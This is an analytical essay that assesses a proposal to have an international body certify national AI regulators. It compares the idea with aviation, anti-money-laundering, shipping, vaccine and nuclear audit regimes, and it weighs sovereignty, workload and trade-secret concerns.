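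American experts visited Mexico several times over the next two years to help its authority correct the faults. The FAA restored Category 1 on 14 September 2023, nearly 28 months after the downgrade, and Mexican airlines could expand again (the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023)). The FAA had also downgraded Mexico in 2010 (Simple Flying's *The FAA Downgrades Mexico’s Air Safety Rating* (2021)). Mexico corrected its faults within months that time, but the improvement didn't last.

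The American penalty is milder than the one in the IAIO proposal, which would close certified markets to AI products from a country that failed. It is harsher on countries with no existing flights to the United States than on those with some, because a Category 2 country with none cannot start any. However, the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* let an airline from a Category 2 country offer new services with an aircraft and crew leased from a properly supervised airline elsewhere. The AI equivalent might be a company in a country that failed selling a product built on a model from a certified country.

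The European Union makes exceptions to its bans for individual airlines. It banned every Indonesian airline in 2007, readmitted the national carrier Garuda and a few others in 2009 after checking them, and lifted the last bans in 2018. This approach is fairer to careful airlines in badly regulated countries, but it required European officials to assess the airlines directly.

International and national judgements can also differ. ICAO declared a significant safety concern about Thailand in 2015, and the FAA downgraded the country to Category 2 later that year. ICAO lifted its concern in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Category 1, and with it full access to the American market, until April 2025, more than seven years later.

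### Do audits prevent accidents?

As evidence that the ICAO regime works, Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019. Passenger numbers grew many thousandfold over the same period, so the raw counts greatly understate how much safer flying has become. Even with only thousandfold growth, accidents per passenger would have fallen by more than 99.9 per cent.

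They are much weaker evidence about audits. The comparison begins in 1944, a year of world war and 55 years before ICAO's compulsory audits started. During the period compared, jet engines replaced piston engines on most large airliners, radar spread, pilots began to train in simulators, and aircraft gained warnings of nearby terrain and other traffic. Investigators also learned from crashes. ICAO's standards helped to spread many of these improvements, but countries could have adopted them without an international audit.

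The two numbers, which come from a private database called the Aviation Safety Network, also depend on what counts as an accident. Travel News' *ICAO report shows drop in aviation safety* reported that ICAO counted 95 accidents in 2024, fewer than in 2019, so ICAO's 2019 figure must be more than four times the database's 23. Counts for 2025 also differ. ICAO counts 85 accidents, 4 of them fatal. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, counts 51 accidents, including 8 fatal ones, according to the InTravel Report (2026).

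Fatal accidents are now so rare that chance can easily hide the effect of a policy. ICAO counted 10 in 2024 and 4 in 2025, while deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single accident killed 260 people. If fatal accidents happen independently and the underlying risk stays constant at an average of seven a year, the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, gives a 17 per cent chance of four or fewer in a given year and the same chance of ten or more. The count could therefore fall from ten to four without any change in safety.

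ICAO makes a longer comparison in its report on the audit programme. It takes the lowest rate of fatal accidents in any year from 1975 to 1999, applies it to the traffic of later years, and shows that the actual number of accidents was much lower. ICAO accepts that technology and other safety measures contributed. The larger weakness is that the comparison assumes the rate would have stayed flat without audits. If the rate had been falling by 4 per cent a year anyway, it would have dropped by 64 per cent in 25 years.

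Repeat audits provide somewhat better evidence, though they measure regulators' capacity, not accidents. Between 2014 and 2024 ICAO recorded 50 cases in which a state's score rose from one audit to the next, by an average of 20.76 points, and 39 in which it fell, by an average of 15.34. Across all 89 cases, the average change was a rise of about 4.9 points. ICAO takes this as a sign that its programme works. But scores fell in 44 per cent of the repeat audits, and the states that improved might have done so anyway as they grew richer or their airlines expanded.

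A better test would use the order in which countries were first audited. If airlines from countries audited early became safer before airlines from similar countries that had not yet been audited, the audits probably helped. ICAO's analysis of its programme's impact does not make this comparison.

### The 737 MAX and a regulator that others trusted

In 2007 ICAO audited the United States and gave it a score above 90 per cent. Other countries' regulators had long relied on the FAA's approval of American aircraft, and most did so again when the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017.

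The aircraft had new software that could push the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. The software used only one sensor at a time. When that sensor gave a false reading, the software pushed the nose down again and again while the pilots struggled to raise it. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

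American law allowed the FAA to delegate much of its certification work to Boeing employees. During development, Boeing changed the software so that it could move part of the tail about four times as far as the original safety analysis assumed. In October 2019, an international panel convened by the FAA concluded that the agency never properly understood the software as a whole because information about it had reached separate groups of officials in fragments. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the design could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix.

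An audit like ICAO's could easily have missed this, because the FAA had a strong aviation law, experienced engineers and a legal procedure for delegating work. To find that the procedure was failing, an auditor would have had to follow one safety assessment through Boeing and the FAA in detail. The IAIO's auditors might have to follow the assessments of at least a few models in each country in the same way. That would give them more access to companies' secrets than the proposal intends.

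The case also shows how one regulator's mistake can spread when others rely on its approval. After the second crash, other regulators stopped relying on the FAA's approval. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019 and the European Union followed the next day, but the FAA waited until 13 March. European officials then did their own review and let the aircraft return in January 2021, two months after the FAA. No government treated the United States as a Category 2 country, and it is hard to see which one could have accepted the consequences of doing so.

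### Forty recommendations and eleven outcomes

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose two-part assessments the IAIO would probably imitate, applies its standards to about 200 jurisdictions without a treaty. The G7 countries created it in 1989, and regional bodies have since extended its reach. Microsoft commissioned case studies of ICAO, FATF and other bodies for *Global Governance* (2024), which notes that formal treaties were easier to achieve when ICAO began, near the end of the Second World War. FATF may therefore be the more realistic model for a new organization today.

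FATF has 40 recommendations. For example, governments should make money laundering a crime, banks should identify their customers, and authorities should be able to find out who really owns a company. Assessors from other countries rate a government's technical compliance with each recommendation on a four-step scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant". They also rate its effectiveness, from "high" to "low", on each of 11 outcomes, such as whether supervisors correct failings at banks and whether criminals lose their money.

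Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with the 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Few countries have a satisfactory rating on all 40, so the figures presumably describe average compliance. They also cover only half of FATF's assessment. The other half is effectiveness, where the results in the same 2022 FATF report are much less encouraging. For example, 52 per cent of countries had the necessary laws and powers to discover who owns companies, but only 9 per cent were effective at it.

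The gap is similar to ICAO's. It exists because a government with a majority in parliament can pass a law in a few months but needs years to train investigators. It also may not want them to succeed if the owners of suspicious companies are influential. Even a good effectiveness rating does not prove that there is less money laundering, because nobody can measure a secret activity well. Trager and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote.

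### What a grey listing costs

FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. Countries on the grey list are monitored more closely and have agreed to fix their weaknesses by set dates. FATF asks all governments to apply stricter checks to financial dealings with countries on the black list and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures. North Korea and Iran have been on the black list for many years, and Myanmar joined them in 2022. A country with a poor assessment usually has a year to improve before FATF decides whether to list it.

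Many banks become more cautious about dealing with a grey-listed country, although FATF does not tell them to stop. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold compared 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. They estimated that a grey listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP.

A 2016 study of international bank payments by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found that the number of payments a country received from abroad fell by up to 10 per cent after a grey listing, while the number it sent did not change. This suggests an effect large enough for a government to notice, though smaller than Kida and Paetzold's estimate, which measures something different. Their estimate is also harder to trust, because countries often join the list during political or economic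 trouble, which can drive investors away by itself. Kida and Paetzold controlled for many economic differences, but they could not control for everything that investors knew.

These losses give governments a reason to act. The political scientist Julia Morse, who also wrote a chapter for Microsoft's volume, found that countries on FATF's lists criminalized terrorist financing sooner than comparable unlisted countries. Pakistan returned to the grey list in 2018. In February 2020, a few days before an FATF meeting, a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of terrorist financing. The timing suggests that outside pressure can influence courts as well as legislation, though perhaps only in the cases that foreign assessors are watching. FATF removed Pakistan from the list in October 2022.

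### Are powerful states spared?

Critics of FATF say that it punishes weak states for faults it tolerates in strong ones. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but FATF did not put it on the grey list. FATF can partly defend that decision by pointing to its rules. At the time, one way a country could be listed was to be rated "low" on at least six of the 11 outcomes. The United States was rated "low" on one and "high" on four.

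Larger economies have spent time on FATF's grey list, including the United Arab Emirates and two FATF members, Turkey and South Africa. But FATF's members decide by consensus, so a major power with a few allies can block a decision. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not list the country, although Ukraine had asked it to. The charge is therefore hard to prove in the American case and more plausible for the largest powers in general.

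The US Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their real owners to the government, and FATF raised the American rating in March 2024. A year later, the US Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement. A country can thus correct a fault, get a better rating and then undo the correction. The IAIO would need to reopen a certificate as soon as a government changed an important rule, rather than wait for the next audit.

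### Ships that can choose their regulator

A ship must follow the rules of the country where its owner registers it, known as its flag state. Owners can choose almost any country, and some of the largest registries belong to Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, although most of the owners live elsewhere. A strict flag state may lose ships to a lenient one. AI laboratories cannot move quite as easily, but they could train or run models abroad. Shipping is therefore a useful test of whether audits can restrain competition between countries to attract business with lenient rules.

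The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, made its audits of member states compulsory in 2016 after a decade of voluntary ones. Auditors examine how well a state applies the main treaties on safety, pollution and crew training, and are supposed to return about every seven years. States do not have to publish the full results. Many states delegate inspections of the ships registered with them to private companies that the shipowners pay, which creates a conflict of interest like the one at Boeing.

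Trager and colleagues stress that non-compliance can have "serious and far reaching" economic consequences, because ports can detain ships or refuse them entry. The phrase comes from IMO guidance on maritime security and does not describe the effects of the IMO's audits. Under a separate system, port officials can board a foreign ship, inspect it and hold it until the owner corrects any dangerous faults. Authorities in Europe and Canada share their inspection results and rank flag states by how often their ships fail.

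The shared system also rewards audits. A ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag state performs well in port inspections and has been through an IMO audit. Ports then need to inspect it only every two or three years, instead of about every six months for a high-risk ship. This gives owners a small financial reason to prefer a well-run registry. An IAIO could similarly give products from certified countries faster approval, which would be easier to defend under trade law than a ban. Port inspections also provide evidence about a flag state that doesn't depend on what its own officials say. Importing countries could likewise test a sample of foreign models and send the results to the IAIO.

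### The WHO's test for vaccine exporters

The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses medicines regulators against more than 250 indicators and places each at one of four maturity levels. Level 3 means the regulator is stable and works well. The WHO estimates that only about three in ten national regulators have reached it.

Vaccine manufacturers generally need their national regulator to pass the assessment before they can sell to some of the world's largest buyers. UN agencies such as UNICEF generally buy vaccines that the WHO has approved through a process called prequalification, and a manufacturer cannot apply unless the WHO considers its national regulator functional. China's regulator passed the WHO's assessment in 2011, and the first Chinese vaccine won prequalification in 2013. Of all these schemes, this one is the closest to jurisdictional certification, because an international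 body judges the regulator and companies lose access to a market if it fails. The WHO also examines the vaccine itself, so the national regulator's approval is necessary but not sufficient.

Since 2022 the WHO has had a further category, "WHO-listed authorities", for the strongest regulators. Other countries can rely on these regulators' decisions instead of repeating the work. The regulators of Switzerland, South Korea and Singapore were listed first, in October 2023, and those of the United States and most European countries followed in May 2024. Before the category existed, buyers often relied on an informal group of "stringent" regulators, mostly from rich countries that had helped write the international guidelines. Now even the best-known authorities must undergo an assessment to be listed, and the IAIO would have to insist on the same.

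The WHO lists an authority for particular functions and types of product, because competence in one area may not extend to others. India's regulator, for example, passed a WHO assessment for vaccines in 2017. In October 2022 the WHO warned that contaminated cough syrups from an Indian company might be linked to the deaths of 66 children in the Gambia. State authorities license drug factories in India, and the vaccine assessment had not covered their work on syrups. A single certificate for everything an AI regulator does could hide similar differences, since a regulator might be good at checking whether companies protect their models from theft but poor at judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

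### When audits changed what regulators did

Governments made the clearest changes when a poor result threatened businesses they cared about. In 2014 the FAA downgraded India to Category 2, mainly because India had too few full-time, qualified inspectors for its growing airline industry. According to the law firm Pillsbury, United and American Airlines had already ended their agreements to sell seats on flights by Jet Airways, a large private Indian airline. India hired more inspectors and regained Category 1 in 2015. Costa Rica took longer to recover its Category 1 rating, which it lost in May 2019 and regained in early 2021 (the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Upgrades Costa Rica’s Safety Assessment Rating*).

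In these cases, the government could also identify and correct the fault. Hiring inspectors is easier than making them independent of the airlines they inspect. Countries can also sometimes change a great deal without a public penalty. The Oman Observer's *Oman ranked 5th globally for implementing air safety measures* reported that Oman's ICAO score had risen to 95.95 per cent from 60.47 per cent in 2020, when the country ranked 133rd in the world. Pride and the wish to attract airlines may have been enough to motivate the change.

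ICAO's scores allow a rough check on whether penalties matter in general. The FAA's assessments concentrate on the licensing of personnel, the operation of aircraft and their airworthiness. In 2024 the average ICAO score was 76 per cent in these three areas and 63 per cent in accident investigation, air navigation and airports, where a country risks less from the FAA. The gap may reflect the penalties, but it may also reflect a later start, since the lower-scoring areas only joined ICAO's audits in 2005, six years after the others. Since 2014 the two groups have improved by almost the same amount, 6.6 and 6.1 points. Penalties may well have speeded up the early reforms, but they do not seem to have made much difference to recent progress worldwide.

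Accident investigation has improved least, by only 2.6 points in ten years. IATA found that, for accidents between 2019 and 2023, governments completed 63 per cent of reports on time, and only 19 per cent in Africa (UBC's *Global airline safety improves in 2025 despite rise in fatalities*). A government has little to gain from hurrying an investigation that may embarrass its own regulator, and its airlines seldom lose a route because a report is late. An IAIO that wanted countries to share reports of AI accidents would face the same reluctance, unless countries risked losing their certificates for reporting late.

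Auditors also have to return to check what officials do in practice. In 2025 ICAO's programme recorded 2,862 new findings and closed 985. ICAO completed 20 audit activities that year, and states postponed seven. It has recently trained more than 110 auditors to tell whether people use a safety procedure properly or it merely exists. Without such checks, a regulator has more reason to prepare good documents than to supervise well.

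Finally, a regulator needs money and staff to respond to an audit. ICAO's *Strengthening Regulatory Oversight and Evolving Institutional Frameworks* (2026) describes aviation authorities that lack stable funding and qualified staff, and some whose governments keep the fees that airlines pay for supervision. ICAO recommends protecting that income and separating regulators from the state's commercial interests in aviation. Small countries can also share inspectors through regional organizations, although each government remains responsible for the result.

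## Would it protect sovereignty, scale up and avoid an international licensing body?

Governments already let outsiders audit their aviation, finance and medicines regulators, so auditing an AI regulator would not be a new kind of intrusion. Trager and colleagues also argue that their design would preserve national sovereignty, that small countries could afford to take part, and that no international inspector would need to enter the leading laboratories.

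### What a certified state keeps and gives up

A certified state would still write its own AI law, run its own regulator and decide how to punish companies. An international licensing agency, by contrast, could refuse to let a French laboratory train a model, taking away France's power to decide what a French company may do in France. If the IAIO refused France a certificate, the laboratory could still train the model under French law, though it might lose its foreign customers.

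In exchange, foreign officials would judge France's laws and civil servants, and France would lose its certificate if its parliament went below the minimum standards. The enforcement clause would also require France to restrict AI trade with countries it may have no dispute with.

The outside judgement is probably the smallest of these drawbacks, because anybody can grade a government without its consent. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts countries into tiers by their rules for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks largely by themselves. A country reaches tier B if it has any policy specific to agents. Tier A also requires rules on permissions or oversight and a record of regulatory action, and the top tier adds traceability. These grades have no legal effect, so a government can ignore them more easily than it could the IAIO's, which other countries' trade laws would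 depend on. Grading can also be unfair to small countries. A country where nobody sells agents has little opportunity for regulatory action, so it may be stuck in tier B however good its rules are.

The minimum standards would take away more sovereignty than they first appear to, because they would keep changing. Trager and colleagues want the IAIO to revise them rapidly and national regulators to adopt each revision promptly. A parliament that signed up would therefore be accepting rules not yet written. In aviation, Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that founded ICAO, lets a state that finds a standard impracticable notify ICAO that its own rules differ. The state remains a member, and other governments decide whether the difference worries them. The IAIO would require full compliance, but it could instead allow declared exceptions where the auditors found that a country's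 alternative controlled the same risk. That would also fit the *US-Shrimp* rulings.

### Is consent free when refusal closes markets?

No state would have to join, which answers many objections about sovereignty. Harack lists the absence of a treaty among the design's advantages, and states could leave easily without one. But a treaty protects the states that sign it, usually by giving parliaments a vote, letting governments record reservations and setting out a procedure for disputes.

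Consent also means less when refusing is very expensive. Arvenia joined because staying out would have cost it $10 billion a year in exports, while joining cost $7 billion. It paid neither before the regime existed, so on these figures the regime leaves it $7 billion a year worse off, even though it consented. But the figures leave out the value of safety. If Arvenia's government thought better regulation at home and abroad was worth more than $7 billion a year to its people, it would want the regime anyway, and the trade rules would mainly reassure it that other countries were complying too.

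International law does not generally treat economic pressure as coercion that cancels a state's consent. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty that a state accepted under an unlawful threat of force. Some developing countries wanted the rule to cover economic pressure too, but the treaty conference adopted only a separate declaration condemning it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not breach the general principle of non-intervention, although it violated a treaty between the two countries.

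Importing countries have sovereignty too, and a government may reasonably want to decide which AI products its hospitals buy. Published standards would make its decisions easier to predict than the American export decision that cut off European users in June 2026. This is a good defence of the basic version of the proposal. It is weaker with the enforcement clause, because an importing country that trusted Arvenia and kept buying from it would lose its own certificate.

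### Do states without a seat gain or lose?

In *When the framework doesn't fit*, Deasey-Weinstein describes AI governance in the Cayman Islands, which have 89,000 people, a small civil service and no dedicated AI regulator. Small jurisdictions have to follow rules they had no part in writing, which assume institutions they lack. According to a 2024 UN report, 118 countries took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Deasey-Weinstein wants "a different route to the same destination" for small countries, not a lower standard. For example, the Cayman Islands are considering giving AI work to their financial regulator and ombudsman, which the IAIO's rules would allow.

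The Cayman Islands are a British territory, so the IAIO would have to decide whether Britain's certificate covered them. FATF assesses the territory separately, and kept it on the grey list from February 2021 to October 2023, but has never put Britain on that list. Critics already accuse FATF of sparing powerful states.

Trager and colleagues want the IAIO's board to include states without frontier developers, but most of these states would still have no seat at any given time. For comparison, ICAO's governing Council has 36 of the organization's 193 member states. The other 157 have no seat during the Council's three-year term, although they can vote in the Assembly that elects it. In the September 2025 election, ten states won seats as countries "of chief importance in air transport" and twelve as large contributors of facilities for air navigation (ALA, 2025).

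The effect on a country without a seat would depend largely on what it trades. A country that exports no AI would benefit from stricter supervision of foreign laboratories and might not need a certificate itself. But if it wanted one, the enforcement clause could make it give up cheap AI from uncertified suppliers. A small exporter would face more risk, because governments with competing companies would hold the reserved seats and could write standards that suit those companies.

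Both kinds of country have little influence today because large markets make rules at home and everybody else adapts. A few guaranteed seats would give them more influence.

### Would auditing states mean fewer inspections?

There are fewer than 200 countries, while the number of AI models has no obvious limit. An organization that audits states should therefore cope better with a growing industry than one that licenses every model. So far, though, licensing models directly would have been less work than auditing states.

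By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. They came from about 12 developers in the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia. The earliest, OpenAI's GPT-4, came out in March 2023, so an international licensor using that threshold would have handled about 15 models a year. Including another 22 models that might also have exceeded the threshold raises the figure to about 24 a year.

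For comparison, ICAO carried out 97 activities under its safety audit programme between 2022 and 2024, or about 32 a year, including workshops and off-site reviews as well as full audits. Even if all of them had been full audits, ICAO would need six years at that rate to audit every member once, which would be much too slow for AI.

An international licensing body would have to examine every new model, sometimes more than once, so its yearly workload would grow with the industry. A body that certifies national regulators would only have to audit each participating state periodically, so its workload would stop growing once most countries had joined.

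Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The projection also has a conservative scenario, in which the total rises from 10 to 61 over those three years, and an aggressive one, in which it rises from 80 to 528. Assuming steady percentage growth in between, an international licensor would receive these numbers of new models:

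| Year | Conservative scenario | Median scenario | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8 | 30 | 70 |
| 2028 | 15 | 59 | 131 |
| 2029 | 28 | 117 | 247 |

If the IAIO audited 32 states a year, auditing states would take fewer examinations than licensing models from 2028 onwards in the median scenario. That point would come by 2027 in the aggressive scenario and not before 2030 in the conservative one. The date also depends heavily on how often models and states are examined. If the licensor examined each model both before training and before release, auditing would already take fewer examinations in 2026, when the median projection has about 20 new models needing 40 examinations. But if the IAIO audited all 193 countries every two years, it would carry out about 97 audits a year, and auditing would not take fewer examinations until 2029.

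The choice of threshold affects a licensor's workload even more. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would come within a factor of ten of the largest training run at the time. Their median is a stable 14 to 16 a year until 2028, so a licensor using this threshold would probably have no more work than the IAIO in that period. With a threshold fixed at 10^25 operations, they expect the total to rise from about 30 models in April 2025 to 165 by the end of 2028, an average of 37 new models a year. A moving threshold keeps the workload small by dropping models that are no longer near the frontier, but a model that can help someone make a weapon is still as dangerous after a larger one appears.

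Judging by Anthropic's recent models, these forecasts may be too high for thresholds of 10^26 operations. A licensor would probably respond by lowering its threshold, which would bring the number of models back up. It could also license companies. Epoch AI's list included only about a dozen developers, and an international agency could afford to keep a permanent team at each.

Certification would add audits of states to the examination of models. In the median scenario for 2027, the IAIO would audit 32 states and national regulators would still have to examine 30 models, for a total of 62 examinations, compared with 30 under direct licensing. The advantage of certification is that the countries with the laboratories would do about half the work and pay for it. Direct licensing would save fewer examinations than these figures suggest if governments insisted on examining the models themselves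 as well.

### Pooled inspectors and data centres

The case for certification is stronger for data centres than for models. Inspecting many sites directly takes a lot of work. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections and similar checks at over 1,300 locations, more than ninety times the number of activities in ICAO's audit programme in an average year. Its inspectors spent over 14,000 days at such sites in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. An international AI agency that enforced the 2023 report's sample licence for data centres might need a similar operation. If 500 data centres had at least 1,000 specialised chips and each was inspected four times a year, inspectors would make 2,000 visits a year. National regulators could divide those visits among themselves and would usually have shorter distances to travel.

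Small countries are the exception, because many could not staff even a modest regulator. Aviation regulators are often short of qualified staff, even after 25 years of audits. The firm-monitoring service would let small countries share the IAIO's inspectors. The IAEA has about 350 inspectors, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. It applies its safeguards in 190 states, so it needs fewer than two inspectors per state. If each of those states kept its own team of only five, they would need 950 people in total.

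But the saving comes from having international inspectors, so it is at least as good an argument for direct inspection as for certification. Trager and colleagues combine the two systems, with national regulators in the large AI states and shared inspectors elsewhere. This seems sensible, since most small countries would have no work for a full-time inspector.

### How national regulators would shield company secrets

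To examine a frontier model thoroughly, examiners may need its internal parameters or access to the environment in which the company trained it. Trager and colleagues worry that such access would help dangerous knowledge spread. An examiner could learn about algorithms, data techniques or training settings, through official duties or without permission. Somebody could also copy the examiner's records, on site or through a cyberattack. They think such leaks would be likely if an international body scrutinized the most advanced companies, and add that some governments are believed to have used the IAEA to learn technological secrets.

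The proposal would make each national regulator a "firewall" between its companies and the IAIO. An American company would show its training records to American officials, who have a national interest in protecting them. The IAIO would see the regulator's laws, procedures and staff. This would also limit the damage from a break-in. An intruder at the American regulator could steal American companies' secrets, but not the Chinese and French secrets that a central inspectorate might also hold.

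The firewall would have to let some information through. The auditors in Arvenia could tell that its regulator was weak only by comparing a laboratory's declaration with a data centre's report. In doing so, they learned how many chips the laboratory had used and for how long, which a competitor might find useful. The more thoroughly the IAIO tests a regulator's effectiveness, the more company files its auditors have to open. They could reduce the risk of leaks by reading a small sample at the regulator's offices and taking away only their conclusions.

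There would be no firewall in a country that used the firm-monitoring service, because international staff would examine its companies directly. Trager and colleagues write that these staff would "monitor and certify actors for compliance". The 2023 report recommends the service partly for countries whose cybersecurity is too weak to protect sensitive data. It therefore treats the IAIO as a risk to the leading states' secrets but a safer place for other countries' secrets. These positions can be consistent, because countries differ greatly in how well they protect data. But a company in a small country would have to reveal its methods to an organization partly governed by the home states of its larger rivals, while those rivals would reveal theirs only to regulators at home.

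### Is the alternative really an international licensor?

Supporters of certification often compare it with an "IAEA for AI", but the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use and leaves the licensing of reactors to national regulators. Microsoft advises governments to decide which functions they need before choosing an institution to copy. Inspection and licensing are different functions, and the proposals in *International AI Institutions* vary in which functions they give an agency. The campaign group PauseAI wants an international agency to approve large training runs and deployments, which would be licensing. Guest's proposed agency would verify compliance with training standards through on-site inspections and mechanisms built into chips. Chesterman's would write safety standards, work out who was responsible for "rogue" AI and give early notice of emergencies.

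Trager and colleagues point out that IAEA inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty verify only what states without nuclear weapons declare. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states let the agency apply safeguards at selected facilities under voluntary agreements. This makes the IAEA a poor precedent for frontier AI. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, 32 came from developers in the United States, China or France, all nuclear-weapon states. The IAEA mostly inspects countries that have given up nuclear weapons, but an AI inspectorate would have to start with the countries that lead the field and are best able to refuse inspection.

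Direct inspection does not guarantee knowledge either. For 2024, the IAEA could conclude for only 75 states that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 92 others, it could conclude this only about the material the government had declared, and for 15 it could draw no conclusion.

Inspectors also need the host country's cooperation. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025 after Israeli and American attacks, and the inspectors had to leave. The IAEA stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026 because of the military conflict (IAEA, 2026). By June it had resumed verification only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. According to a joint statement that the UK government (2026) published that month, the agency could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about the declared nuclear material it had been unable to verify, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched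 uranium.

A government could also refuse to admit the IAIO's auditors, but the consequences might come sooner than under the IAEA. The IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, a process that Trager and colleagues consider too political and slow for AI. A country that refused an IAIO audit would lose its certificate, and its trading partners' laws would already set out the response. Those partners would still have to enforce their laws, and they might hesitate if the country was powerful.

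That penalty would affect a laboratory that depends on exports much as losing a licence would, so the IAIO would resemble a licensor in one respect. If it withdrew Arvenia's certificate, every AI company in Arvenia would lose its certified markets at once, including those that had followed every rule. But a company that loses a licence can correct its own faults and reapply, while Arvenia's laboratory would have to wait for its government to repair the regulator.

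A certifying body could also gain more direct powers later. Belfield suggests that companies might eventually let the proposed International AI Agency's own auditors into their data centres to test compliance with international standards. Governments that want only a certifier would need to write that limit into the IAIO's founding rules.

### When good standards depend on secrets

Trager and colleagues concede that keeping international staff out of laboratories would not fully protect secrets, because a standard can itself contain sensitive knowledge. Many tests don't need such knowledge. The IAIO could probably write standards for detecting bias, or for checking whether a model gives instructions for terrorism, without learning how companies build their best models. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had run related tests on models from Anthropic and OpenAI by 2023. But a standard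 for preventing people from adding dangerous new abilities to a released model might have to describe how to add them.

Suppose developers need a licence to train a model with more than 10^24 operations, and an American laboratory discovers how to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing. The threshold should then fall to 10^23, but explaining the change could reveal the advance to competitors and hostile governments. Trager and colleagues reply that, until the idea spreads, it may be enough for the American regulator to know. This works only while the discovery stays in one country. If a laboratory in Arvenia made the same discovery independently, it could train such a model without a licence because Arvenia's threshold would still be 10^24.

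The 2023 report's partial remedy comes from the IAEA. After the Gulf War of 1991 exposed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency decided to consider information from national intelligence services while keeping its own ability to check it. Governments feared exposing their sources, so the agency made staff sign nondisclosure agreements, showed intelligence to only a few of them, punished leaks and improved its security. States could also brief the director general privately. Allison Carnegie, who co-wrote the 2023 report, and Austin Carson argued in a 2019 article that these measures led governments to share more intelligence.

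The IAIO could copy these procedures, but they would probably work less well for algorithms. An inspector can check a tip about a hidden nuclear site by going there, without learning which satellite or informant found it. To check that a threshold needs lowering, the IAIO would need some evidence of the new method's efficiency, and rivals could infer from even a benchmark score and a compute figure that something better existed.

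Private briefings also depend on a director general whom rival governments trust and cannot spy on. According to heise online, the administration of George W. Bush wiretapped Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general of the IAEA, because it thought he was too lenient towards Iran. If China told the head of the IAIO about a Chinese laboratory's methods in confidence, it would have to assume that American intelligence might be listening.

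A state could instead recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason for it. Trager and colleagues accept that this may be less persuasive. If the United States wanted every country to restrict a certain training technique and would not say why, China could reasonably suspect that the aim was to slow down Chinese companies.

Technology might eventually make some of this secrecy unnecessary. Ho and colleagues suggest that automated monitoring, perhaps using AI, could examine large training runs closely without exposing what the company wants to protect. If this worked, it would help the IAIO's auditors but also remove one of the main objections to direct international inspection. Governments would still have to agree on the monitoring system, which they have often failed to do in arms control. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, still has no system of inspections.

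Trager and colleagues expect procedures like the IAEA's to help but not fully solve the problem. They think leading AI states will sometimes withhold information even when sharing it would serve the public. A country could then pass its audit by enforcing standards the leading laboratories already know are inadequate.

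## Are governments able and willing to take part?

The IAIO can certify a country's AI regulator only if the country has one. In 2023 Trager and colleagues presumed that the leading AI states had begun to regulate AI, and thought that national systems combining liability with licensing "or a close substitute" would probably emerge in the coming years. Their design also requires governments to agree on minimum standards, restrict trade with a great power that fails to meet them, and trust an auditor that their rivals help to run. By December 2026 the prediction about national regulation had partly come true, but the other conditions had not been met even in part.

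### Do the leading AI powers have a substitute for licensing?

The sample licences in the 2023 report would require companies to get permission before they train a large model. No leading AI power requires this now, but a different system might still satisfy an auditor if it required developers to submit to tests, had staff who understood the results and let officials stop a dangerous release.

| Jurisdiction | Must developers of frontier models submit to tests? | Who can interpret the results? | Can officials stop a release? |
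|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No, access is voluntary | National Security Agency and Commerce Department | Not under the June 2026 order |
| European Union | Yes, for the largest models | The European Commission's AI Office and outside experts | They can require a developer to withdraw a model |
| United Kingdom | No | AI Security Institute | No power specific to AI models |
| China | Yes, for services offered to the public | State-backed laboratories and institutes | Yes, for those services |

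The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the American order of 2 June 2026, does not forbid mandatory licences, although commentators often describe it as ruling them out. Its section on frontier models does not authorize a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, but Congress could still pass a licensing law, and an agency could still use powers it has under other laws.

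Governments seem unlikely to be able or willing to take part soon. Trump had planned to sign a broader version of his executive order on AI cyber threats on 21 May (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). He postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. In September he hosted American executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes the agreement as mainly self-regulation.

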